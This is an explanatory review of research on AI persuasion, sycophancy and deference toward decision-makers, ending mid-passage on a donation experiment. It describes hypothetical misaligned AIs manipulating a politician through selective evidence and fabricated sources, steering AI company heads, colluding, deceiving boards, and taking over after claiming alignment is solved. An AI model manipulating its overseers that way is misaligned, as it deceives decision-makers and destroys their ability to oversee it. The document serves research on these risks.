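# AI persuasion and flattery aimed at individual decision-makers: what the evidence shows

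## What persuasion, sycophancy and deference mean and how they are measured

Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For several years researchers have studied whether these systems can change people's opinions, whether they tell people what they want to hear, and whether they treat important people differently. Most of that work concerns the general public. A narrower question is whether an AI system could steer decision-makers, meaning people whose own choice commits an organisation or a government, such as a chief executive, a director or a minister. For example, ten such people might decide when to release a very powerful AI system, what it may do and whether to pause it, while each of them consults that same system every working day.

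There is now evidence that people at the companies that build AI models use them daily. According to PBS's *OpenAI focuses on business users amid competition with rival Anthropic* (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has ChatGPT summarise her emails and her messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. In introducing a series on how it runs on its own technology, OpenAI writes of AI moving from pilots to systems that "shape daily decisions". Staff also get new models before the public does. In Liberty's *Living One Model Ahead* (2026), Thibault Sottiaux, the head of OpenAI's coding product, says that productivity rose so much in the months when only the company had its Astra model that his team brought some plans forward by half a year. The people who decide about a new model may therefore be among its first users, before many outsiders can test it. It is much less clear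 from these accounts how far chief executives rely on a model's advice. Friar's example is about summaries, though a model that summarises messages also selects what the reader sees.

The worry is greatest for a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues that a highly capable agent with the wrong objectives would plausibly have reason to seek power over people to achieve those objectives, and influence over the few who could stop it would be one form of such power. A model can also persuade or flatter without being misaligned; for instance, its developer or operator may have told it to.

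### Who moves towards whom

Persuasion moves the listener towards the speaker's position. In sycophancy, the speaker shifts towards the listener, agreeing, praising or validating at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Deference to status means yielding more readily to people of higher status, as when a model gives way to a minister on a point where it would hold firm against a student.

An executive might ask an AI model whether to launch a product in March or June. A model trying to persuade the executive to choose March argues for March whatever the executive thinks. A sycophantic model recommends whichever month the executive already favours. A model that defers to status does the same, but more readily for the chief executive than for an intern.

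Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that AI researchers use "sycophancy" quite differently from dictionaries, which define it as insincere praise of powerful people for the speaker's own benefit. Recent AI research mostly leaves out the motive, because experimenters can rarely observe intent in a model's output, and usually refers to a "user", who could be anyone. A high sycophancy score therefore shows that a model agrees with or praises users too much, perhaps all of them equally, but not that it flatters powerful people for its own benefit.

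Sycophancy can be directed at a person's beliefs or at the person. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be bad. The model's judgement has changed if it now calls the poem excellent, but not if it warmly acknowledges the user's taste and then lists the poem's flaws. Social sycophancy protects the user's self-image through praise or validation, whether or not the factual answer also changes. Flattery is a broader term for any praise or agreement that pleases its target, whether or not the speaker wants something in return.

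Flattery can aid persuasion by making people more willing to listen. Isley and colleagues showed 200 paid participants pairs of replies to people who had asked whether they had behaved badly. Both replies told the asker that they were in the wrong, but one was more receptive and acknowledged more of the asker's side. Participants expected the asker to be more likely to listen to the more receptive reply. The study did not check whether the askers did listen, and the researchers regard receptive language as a virtue that people should not confuse with flattery. Still, if such wording makes people more willing to listen to honest criticism, it could presumably do the same for self-serving advice.

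Flattery alone doesn't push decisions in a consistent direction. A model that only agrees will endorse release to an executive who favours release and delay to one who favours delay. In a hypothetical test, a model might rate its support for release from 0 to 100, first for the executive who favours it and then for the one who opposes it. The gap between the ratings measures sycophancy, and their midpoint shows which way the model leans overall. Ratings of 80 and 20 are 60 points apart, which is very sycophantic, but their midpoint is 50, so the model has no overall lean. Ratings of 90 and 40 are 50 points apart, so this model is slightly less sycophantic. It still agrees with both executives, but its midpoint of 65 shows an overall lean towards release.

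A lean toward release doesn't prove that the model is steering people, since release may be the better choice. Showing that would require some idea of what a sound adviser would recommend, or evidence that the midpoint moves when the model's own interests are at stake. A model that agrees with everyone, without favouring either option, can also do harm. If eight of the ten decision-makers already favour release, it will make those eight more confident in the same choice.

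### How preference training works

Much of a chatbot's manner comes from preference training, which means training a model on human judgements of which answer is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method. Developers start with a base model, which has learned to continue text from an enormous body of writing, and train it on example questions and answers until it responds to questions reliably. People then compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score for how good people would probably think it is. Finally, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers skip the reward model and train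 the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

The score is only a stand-in for quality, and a chatbot can learn to raise the score without improving its answers. People often prefer answers that match their views, and *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) attributed sycophancy partly to this preference. However, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) traced sycophancy in three open models and found that most of it was already present before preference training.

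### Measuring persuasion

Experiments on persuasion measure its effect on people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, then rated the stance again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group instead chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic.

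The control group matters because ratings can change without the persuader's influence, as when people have second thoughts or read the statement more carefully the second time. Suppose both groups start at an average of 45 (again, the numbers are invented). The people who met the persuader finish at 58, and the control group finishes at 47. The first group rose 13 points, but 2 of those would have come anyway, so the persuasive effect is 58 minus 47, or 11 percentage points (pp).

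That subtraction uses only the final ratings. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier experiment, likewise defines the effect as the difference between groups in average opinion after the conversation. This works because researchers assign people to groups at random, so the groups should start out alike. The starting ratings help correct for any differences that remain by chance.

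An effect of 11 percentage points is an average, so it does not mean that 11% of people changed their minds. Everyone might have moved by 11 points, or a fifth of them by 55 while the rest did not move. This distinction may hardly matter for a national campaign, but it matters a lot for ten decision-makers.

Researchers can use the same subtraction to measure effects on choices. Hackenburg and colleagues also let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, so an effect of one percentage point meant an average of one extra penny per person. To see how long an effect lasts, researchers ask the same people again weeks or months later.

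Researchers also vary the persuader to find out what makes it persuasive. One possible factor is claim density, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 when the AI wrote freely and about 12 when they limited it to human typing speed and message length. Another is tailoring, or adapting a message to what the persuader knows about one recipient, such as age, personality, values or past conversations. To isolate its effect, researchers can give the persuader that information in some conversations and withhold it in others.

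These experiments are limited as evidence about leaders in two ways. First, the researchers tell the AI which side to argue, so the experiments measure its ability to persuade, not whether it would try to persuade anyone unprompted. Second, the participants are paid volunteers talking to a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people who would never sign up for such a conversation may respond differently, and that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. An executive's use of an everyday assistant is closer to an existing relationship than to a conversation with a stranger.

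### Measuring sycophancy

Tests of sycophancy measure the model's behavior, usually by asking it the same question with and without a stated opinion from the user. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 models about 42,000 factual questions in three versions: the question alone, with a correct user opinion, and with a wrong one. The opinion could be as simple as "I think the answer is X."

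Their sycophancy rate counts only the questions that a model answers correctly when nobody offers an opinion. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right on its own, and a wrong suggestion turns 15 of those 60 answers wrong, the rate is 15 out of 60, or 25%. The version with a correct opinion guards against treating every move towards the user's view as a fault, since a model that accepts a good correction has improved. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction by defining sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which validates a claim when the situation calls for correction or doubt.

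In a second design, the experimenter objects after the model answers, perhaps only by asking "Are you sure?", and records how often the model abandons a correct answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found this behaviour largely absent from base models but present in every version with later training. This suggests that giving way to an objection and leaning towards an opinion are separate behaviours.

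Social sycophancy is harder to score because advice often has no right answer. The best-known test, ELEPHANT, uses requests for advice, including posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A second model judges whether each reply validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing, and the researchers compare the results with those for replies written by people. Isley and colleagues found a serious weakness in the test, which is that it partly measures tact. When they had a model reword human replies to be more receptive, the sycophancy scores rose even though the verdict on the asker stayed the same in 97.9% of cases.

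Whether a model counts as sycophantic depends heavily on the test used. Ye and colleagues note that a test based on objections to factual answers ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model in its comparison, while ELEPHANT ranked it as the least. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) also observes that the word "sycophancy" implies behaviour meant to win human approval, yet most of these methods involve no human. They measure how far a model's answer moved. Even with better scoring, they would not show whether any person then decided differently, which requires an experiment on people.

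### Measuring deference to status

In status framing, the experimenter keeps the request fixed and changes only the description of the speaker. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, had models play pairs of characters of unequal rank, such as a school principal and a teacher, or a chief financial officer and an accountant. One character tried to persuade the other, starting from arguments taken from an existing set of dialogues. The higher-ranking character did the persuading in half of the set-up, and the lower-ranking one did in the other half. Another model then judged whether the listener was persuaded. If the higher-ranking character succeeds more often, the gap measures authority bias, which means giving a claim more weight because of who makes it when the evidence is the same. A parallel test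 counted how often the listener complied with unsafe requests from each rank.

Small differences in a prompt's wording can decide a test's result. Seo and colleagues had the user claim to be an expert, or announce that they would be evaluating the answer, and found that this made very little difference on factual questions. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) suggests that such tests might miss an effect because anyone can type that they are a professor, so a model may discount the claim. Its prompts instead attribute the opinion to a third party with a recognised title, such as a board-certified physician. The paper also separates skill from institutional role, arguing that calling someone "advanced" gives them none of the standing that such a role does.

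A chief executive who uses the company's own model fits neither pattern well, because the executive doesn't need to state their own rank or invoke a physician's. A workplace assistant with access to the calendar, email and organisation chart could work out who is in charge, and it would have much more evidence than one sentence in a prompt provides.

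## Three views of the danger to a few decision-makers

Some people think a capable misaligned AI could steer leaders on purpose, once months of good advice had taught them to trust it. Others expect AI to resemble the biased experts whom governments and companies already listen to without disaster. Sycophancy researchers think an AI can do harm without any such purpose, because a system that has learned to please people will make leaders surer of whatever they already believe.

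### Steering leaders through trust

Cody Rushing's *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026), an essay on an internet forum, makes a detailed case that leaders are vulnerable. Rushing had run tabletop exercises based on *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might quickly overtake people. At one point, AI systems outperform humans at every remote job and speed up AI research a hundredfold, and players must decide how persuasive those systems are. Rushing believes most players guess too low because they imagine a salesman, whose aims are obvious to buyers. An AI that is nearly always right gives a leader good reason to believe its next claim, so a false claim can go unnoticed among the true ones.

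In Rushing's example, an AI tries to convince a busy politician that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The politician has already learned to take the AI seriously. When it raised concerns about an infrastructure bill, the politician dismissed them. The state then had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, and the politician's approval rating collapsed. The AI spent hours helping to limit the damage.

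The campaign against the adviser takes about a month. The AI makes its claim openly, in its usual helpful tone. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work for a week and has left much of the job to an AI. A think tank report fabricated by an AI has graphs purporting to show that the adviser's foreign policy suggestions were consistently misguided. Emails from constituents, some real and some synthetic, demand action on the issue the adviser said to ignore. The politician asks the AI for the evidence against its claim, as a careful person should, and it offers only the weakest counterarguments. The politician now has half a dozen sources that support the claim, all of which trace back to the same AI.

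The AI succeeds without a brilliant argument because it has been right before and controls much of what the politician reads. Rushing suspects it might not even have to lie, since it could highlight the evidence on one side and ignore the rest. Often there would be no dramatic moment of decision, because the claim about the adviser would be one of many surprising things the AI had said, and the others would have turned out to be true.

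Rushing thinks such an AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as dropping a trusted adviser, but doubts that it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3, or that it would need to. The essay makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It supposes that the AI is trying hard to spread particular falsehoods, either because a foreign government tampered with its training or because it seeks power for itself, that developers cannot easily train this out of it, and that different AIs may collude. The essay therefore describes what could happen if these assumptions held and nobody took precautions.

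Rushing then answers three objections. The first is that governments will adopt AI too slowly for it to reach the people who matter. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network. Legislative staff already use AI assistants to summarise bills and prepare for debates. According to Small Wars Journal's *AI is Not a Replacement for Your Staff. Or Your Therapist* (2026), Major General Hank Taylor, the top US Army officer in Korea, told a convention that "Chat and I are really close lately". Taylor spoke of making personal decisions with the chatbot and encouraged subordinates to do the same. A reader of Rushing's essay added a British case, in which police banned Israeli fans from a football match, citing evidence invented by an AI, including an earlier visit by the team that never took place. The police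 acted on the AI's claim without checking it, though nobody was trying to manipulate them.

Another objection is that people are stubborn, especially when accepting a new belief would go against their interests. Rushing replies by considering how a very capable AI could use each of the things that shape belief. People trust sources that have served them well, and the AI would have an excellent record. They tend to believe what colleagues and authorities believe, but their colleagues would be using the AI too, and the AI would itself become an authority. It could repeat a claim many times, fit it to the person's existing opinions and present it as good for their re-election. It could also select evidence, or fake it as people checked less of its work. A determined habit of checking would be the hardest thing for the AI to get around, but Rushing expects most officials not to have one.

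According to this reply, the politician may have good reasons to keep a loyal adviser, but has stronger reasons to go on trusting the system that saves bills and wins elections, whatever its current claims are.

The last objection is that the truth will come out, because the people a lie harms will speak up. Rushing is pessimistic about this, and points to how long tobacco executives claimed that smoking was safe. An AI that filters a leader's reading might leave out a critic's message or summarise it unfairly. Someone who is losing a job because of the lie might walk into the leader's office and protest, but that would be one argument against many.

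A rival AI might have a better chance of exposing the lie, if it had both the motive and the opportunity. Even then, the leader might favour one AI over the other, or dismiss the matter as the sort of mistake AIs sometimes make. A leader who became suspicious of all AIs would work more slowly than competitors who did not. Much of Rushing's case depends on this last point, because it means that being careful puts even leaders who know about the danger at a disadvantage.

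Rushing suggests some precautions. Governments could set AIs with conflicting goals to check one another, and avoid giving all copies of one AI a huge shared memory through which they could coordinate. Outside researchers could test models for honesty and publicise any lies, and developers could retrain a model once somebody notices it lying. Rushing thinks none of these obviously solves the problem, because the AI has to succeed only occasionally while people may have to be vigilant all the time.

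*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another forum essay, argues that even weaker persuasion would be enough, and its targets are the heads of AI companies rather than politicians. It responds to a friend's objection that there is "mostly an efficient market for power", in which people notice strange events and push back, so nobody can take over a society the way a hacker takes over a computer. The essay replies that Lenin, Napoleon and others gained control of states using only human abilities. It adds that an AI could support many ambitious people, wait for a crisis, and put more effort behind whoever was making progress.

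An AI that could win over one chief executive might not need a crowd of followers. According to the essay, the heads of AI companies are likely to be easier targets than most people, because their careers select for optimism about AI and because people are biased towards things they helped to create. They also control models that write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to almost a billion people. Dassanayake and colleagues likewise treated manipulation by a misaligned AI as a serious risk in a July 2025 analysis.

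One reader of the essay suggested that AI may surpass people at persuasion much later than at mathematics, because evolution has optimised human minds far more for persuasion. Another asked what a persuasive AI would do with power if it still needed humans to run the economy. A third replied that the AI would convince everyone that researchers had solved alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), speed up the deployment of robots until it no longer needed anyone, and then take over. This reader added that events would probably look much the same if researchers really had solved alignment, except for the takeover at the end. If an AI tells an executive that it is safe to go ahead, the executive therefore learns little from the advice itself, because a trustworthy AI and a treacherous one would both give it.

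### One more biased adviser

The main critic in the comments under Rushing's essay thought the story was plausible only for an AI superintelligent at persuasion or at making decisions. The critic expected less capable AIs to be in much the same position as human technical advisers, though with low confidence.

The critic says that technical advisers are often "quite misaligned" themselves, because they exaggerate the threats their own field studies or have political biases. They have real influence, and politicians trust them sometimes too much and sometimes too little. Yet nobody would call them extremely persuasive, and the problem "has not been deadly to democracies". In a hypothetical case, a general who overstates a foreign threat to get more missiles still has to deal with a finance minister who wants to spend less, a diplomat who reads the same intelligence differently, and a prime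 minister who has heard generals say this before. The prime minister can suspect the general's motive without knowing anything about missiles.

The critic also said the comparison would fail if leaders had to "massively defer" to their advisers. That could happen if leaders no longer understood the issues, even after hearing advisers argue against each other, and if the simple default choices had become catastrophic. A leader who can't follow the argument can often refuse to act, or put the decision off for a year, with little harm. But if waiting is itself disastrous, for instance because a rival is about to release something dangerous, a confused leader has no safe choice and must rely on somebody.

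The critic doubted that developers would let their models answer freely on the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned or conscious. The critic then asked Rushing to name something catastrophic that an AI could talk people into but a human adviser could not.

Rushing replied that the essay concerned the very capable systems in the tabletop exercise, which would probably be at least as good as the best humans at both persuasion and decisions. But the AI might not need to be that persuasive, because most of its influence would come from its visible success across many areas and its control over information. Rushing pictured a cross between an executive assistant and an extremely competent adviser, which would summarise documents and conversations, so that the leader would learn about much of the world through it. Human advisers rarely have that position. On Rushing's account,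 they have done limited damage because each could influence only a few decision-makers, and because the leaders still did nearly all the important thinking about whether the advice was true and what the adviser stood to gain.

Rushing replied by pointing to many decisions that might each do little damage but together do a great deal, such as losing confidence in one adviser after another, but had no single catastrophe to name. Rushing agreed that developers would try to control what their models say about the biggest questions, but was unsure that they would do so well enough.

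The critic largely accepted this. *AI 2027* numbers its successive fictional systems, and the critic had been thinking of ones between Agent-3 and Agent-4, while Rushing was describing something between Agent-4 and Agent-5. The critic agreed that leaders would probably feel a strong pull towards deferring to systems as capable as Rushing's on every question of strategy. The remaining dispute was about what to call the problem. The critic preferred "temptation to defer on every strategy question due to AI competence", and found it odd that an essay with "extremely persuasive" in its title made an argument that did not depend much on the AI's skill at persuading.

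Whether the problem is called persuasion or deference affects what researchers should test. If it is persuasion, they can measure how far an AI shifts people's opinions in a conversation, and a small effect is reassuring. That result may mean very little if the problem is deference, because a leader who has handed over strategy no longer needs convincing. Researchers would then do better to test whether the AI's advice is trustworthy and whether anyone near the leader can still tell. In the first comment, the critic had already described the real challenge as building strategic advisers that people can safely rely on once they are too weak to follow events themselves.

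### Agreement without any purpose

Rushing and the critic both assume that the AI has a bias of its own. Sycophancy researchers describe a danger that would remain if it had none. Dan Jurafsky, a linguist and computer scientist, was the senior author of a study of people who asked chatbots about personal conflicts. In Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), he calls sycophancy "a safety issue" that needs regulation and oversight like other safety issues. He says people know that chatbots flatter them but do not realise that the flattery is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". In the research paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) warn that sycophantic models distort decisions and weaken accountability.

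The problem tends to sustain itself through preference training and also because agreeable answers bring users back, which gives developers a reason to keep the answers agreeable. O'Brien (2026) reports in *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'* that the study calls this a set of "perverse incentives". O'Brien also worries about sycophantic AI beyond personal advice, since it could confirm a doctor's first hunch about a diagnosis when the doctor ought to explore further, or push people with strong political opinions towards more extreme ones.

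Kwik (2025), in *Digital Yes-Men*, a paper on military AI that helps officers choose targets and plan operations, argues that in the short term sycophancy aggravates the biases officers already have. The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* announcement (2025) gives the example of an AI that tells an officer a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing. The false answer is an unintended by-product of preference training and of the mostly affirming human language from which the system learned. Over a longer period, Kwik expects the whole organisation to trust the system too much. That seems plausible, since officers who hear their own judgement confirmed every day could easily mistake agreement for accuracy.

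The Chinese military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, has voiced the same concern. According to Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, the newspaper called sycophancy a "severe threat" and judged the dangers far greater in war than in daily life. It warned that AI could validate choices commanders have already made by distorting assessments and ignoring the alternatives. It named intelligence assessment and wargaming among the activities at risk, both of which exist largely to tell commanders things they might not want to hear.

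Something similar could happen in a company. TechTarget describes a chief executive who tries out an idea on an AI assistant before mentioning it to colleagues. An agreeable assistant takes the executive's first preference, finds arguments for it, removes the inconsistencies and returns a polished recommendation. The executive may then bring to the meeting what looks like independent analysis. Rehearsing in private is useful because staff may agree too soon when a leader thinks aloud in front of them. But the assistant has nothing at stake and no authority to reject the idea. Deloitte, a consultancy, found in a 2026 survey of more than 9,000 business and human resources leaders that 60% of executives regularly use AI to support their decisions.

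Leaders' judgement might also weaken through disuse, even if the AI never flattered them. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) cites research suggesting that people who rely on AI for a task can become worse at doing it themselves, and argues that commercial AI tools might leave the US military less able to tell fact from fiction. A leader whose judgement had weakened this way would be easier to mislead, whether by an AI pursuing its own goals or by one that agreed with everything.

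Sycophancy and deliberate steering build trust in opposite ways. Rushing's politician trusts the AI because it objected to a bill and turned out to be right, whereas a sycophantic AI would have praised the bill. This makes it hard to combine remedies for the two. Kwik's proposals include training models to challenge false assumptions and, because changes to the model alone can never completely remove sycophancy, teaching officers to avoid wording that invites agreement. These measures would help against a sycophantic AI, but they would do much less against a misaligned AI that already disagreed with its user whenever disagreement was useful, and might even make it more credible.

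### Serving an ambitious leader

In all of these accounts the leader is misled, but a leader could also be the source of the danger. *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP with a researcher at Forethought, presents the use of AI to seize power as a risk that could be as important as misalignment. A coup ordinarily needs soldiers and officials, who can stop it by refusing to take part. AI systems that could do the same work and were loyal to a single person would remove that obstacle. The interview covers coups by companies and by heads of government who have such systems or exclusive access to powerful AI.

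This differs from manipulation in whose goal the AI advances. In Rushing's example, the politician wants good advice and would be horrified to learn what the AI was doing. A president who orders an AI to help cancel an election knows what it is doing and approves. The president's judgement may be sound in the narrow sense of serving the president's own aims, but the order harms everyone else.

The two dangers also call for different safeguards. Making an AI more obedient protects a leader against an AI with its own agenda, but it also makes the AI more useful to a leader who wants to seize power. An AI that refuses unlawful orders is a safeguard against that kind of leader, though the interview discusses the downsides of AIs that are loyal to the law. An obedient AI isn't necessarily sycophantic, since it could tell a president bluntly that a coup would probably fail and then help plan it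 anyway.

Some cases are mixed. An AI might be secretly loyal to one executive and deceive the rest of the board on that person's behalf. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes another case, in which a misaligned AI might help an ambitious person gain power because it expects to use that person later. The person would feel in control throughout, and for a while an observer might find it very hard to tell who was using whom.

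### Questions of fact behind the disagreement

Some of the disagreement is about how capable future systems will be, which experiments on today's models cannot settle. Much of the rest is about questions that researchers can at least partly test.

1. Are language models more persuasive than skilled people? If they are only about as good, the comparison with human advisers looks stronger. A large advantage would help the case that AI could steer leaders, although Rushing's version relies more on trust than on skill.
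2. Does it help an AI to know a lot about the person it is talking to? Rushing assumes that it does. If personal knowledge adds little, the AI's record and its control over information have to do more of the work.
3. How much do models flatter people, and do people then decide differently? Flattery that pleased leaders but left their choices alone would be a fairly minor problem.
4. Do models give way more readily to users with power or expertise? If so, leaders may get worse advice than the public gets from the same system.
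5. Do executives and experienced professionals respond to AI advice, and to flattery, in the way that other people do? Leaders have long practice with advisers who want something. They may have much less practice with a machine that appears to want nothing.
6. Would a model try to influence particular leaders when nobody had told it to? Deliberate steering by a misaligned AI requires this, but harm from sycophancy does not.
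7. What does an average effect on thousands of people imply about ten? An effect too small to worry about in a survey could still matter if one changed mind were enough to decide the outcome.

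## How persuasive language models are compared with skilled people

In written conversations with strangers, AI is now more persuasive than the people it has been tested against. In four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, AI beat every kind of human persuader they recruited. However, most of the effect on opinions wore off within months, and AI's lead seems to come largely from how much it can write in a few minutes. Whether AI is just one more biased adviser depends partly on whether it argues better than the advisers leaders already have.

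### Champions, canvassers and ordinary people

The first three experiments were about ten British policies. Software randomly assigned each participant to an AI or to a person waiting online, without revealing which. The AI models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, were instructed to persuade by giving information.

To find skilled persuaders, the researchers started with ordinary survey workers, then held a knockout tournament in which 1,154 workers competed over three weeks and 9,475 conversations, and hired the best. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which policies everyone would argue about and spent about eight paid hours researching them. For the third experiment, the researchers hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who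 had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, about £8 bonus per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about £8.50 bonus per conversation, same prizes, three weeks' notice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
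| Coached debaters | 43 | As above, with a bonus of about £10 and eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, same prizes, a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Elite debaters moved people almost twice as far as random laypeople did, so skill clearly matters. AI moved people by about 13 percentage points, roughly one and a half times as far as the elite debaters. That is a solid lead, but it leaves AI far from able to persuade anyone of anything.

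The coached debaters were members of the original group who came back for a second attempt. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. This may have helped a little, but the gain of 1.0 pp was small enough to be due to chance. The AI's 4.1 pp lead over them in the table is based only on the AI's results in the second experiment. On the same basis, its lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 pp, not 4.6.

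The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments, in case a few were far more persuasive than the average. The most persuasive was a coached debater, whose effect was 9.9 percentage points, compared with 13.9 for AI. AI was more persuasive on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among participants who began by opposing the policy, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

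Human persuaders were no more persuasive when they reported relying mainly on stories, the listener's values or open questions than when they relied on facts. Conversations of the first kind made up 71% of the human conversations, and AI's lead over them was 6.0 percentage points.

### Where the lead comes from

A debater in the first experiment took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The AI therefore wrote about 1,900 words in an average conversation of 6.5 turns, compared with fewer than 300 for a coached debater.

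Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive than skilled people because it writes more. This leaves room for more checkable claims, such as a statistic or the result of a similar policy abroad, and more claims move people further. To test this, they slowed the AI down for some participants in the second experiment, so that it took about 92 seconds over each reply and wrote about as much as a debater. It made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 percentage points. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

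The experiment randomly assigned participants to the fast or the slow AI, so this is good evidence that speed and length produce the lead. It is weaker evidence that claims in particular do so, because a slow, terse AI differs in other ways too, such as giving people more time to think of counterarguments. Participants' ratings suggest that information matters. Slowing the AI down cut its scores for strength of argument and for how much people felt they had learned by about 12 points each, but cut its scores for enjoyment and for making people feel understood by only about half as much.

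The other evidence is a correlation across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, in which the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was human or AI made little difference. But 13 averages are few, and nobody varied the number of claims while holding everything else fixed, so persuaders who made more claims might also have been more fluent or better prepared.

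The debaters' results also don't fully fit the theory. Coaching increased the number of claims they made by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies a rise from about three to fewer than five. They were then as persuasive as a slowed AI that was making 12, so something besides the number of claims presumably helped them.

If claims do matter, it might be because each one adds a little to the case, because a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about, or because people take a long list as a sign that the case is strong. Which explanation is right could matter for a minister with good staff, who could probably see through many weak claims but might still fall for the one that suited them.

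Participants were very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Participants could hardly have checked dozens of claims in 15 minutes, and a busy executive might not check them either.

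### Training for persuasion and its cost in accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025) examined what makes some AI persuaders more effective than others, using 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. In each conversation, the model was randomly given one of several instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or provide facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts worked best, with an effect of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals did worse than the plain instruction. On average, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 percentage points of persuasion.

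The researchers also used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked the most promising. This added 2.3 percentage points to the 7.3-point effect of the open models they tested. It made a model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as one version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

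Model size mattered less than later training. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power in training would add 1.6 percentage points to a model's persuasive effect, while two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size but with different later training differed by 3.5 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Developers could therefore make a model noticeably more persuasive without making it bigger, possibly without meaning to.

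Many of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When a recent version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would produce an estimated persuasive effect of 15.9 percentage points, or 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start. An estimated 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

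The falsehoods don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model pushed to make many claims probably includes some bad ones to keep the number up. An AI trained to win arguments could therefore mislead a leader without any intent to deceive, on its part or anyone else's.

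### Getting people to act

A leader's opinion matters mainly because it affects what the leader does. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, a study of 14,779 people, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that talking to an AI raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But they found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. The best way to change someone's opinion may therefore not be the best way to get them to act, and claim density may predict decisions less well than it predicts opinions.

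The fourth experiment in the comparison with experts measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children, and hired 18 of its canvassers. Participants talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers instructed Claude to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

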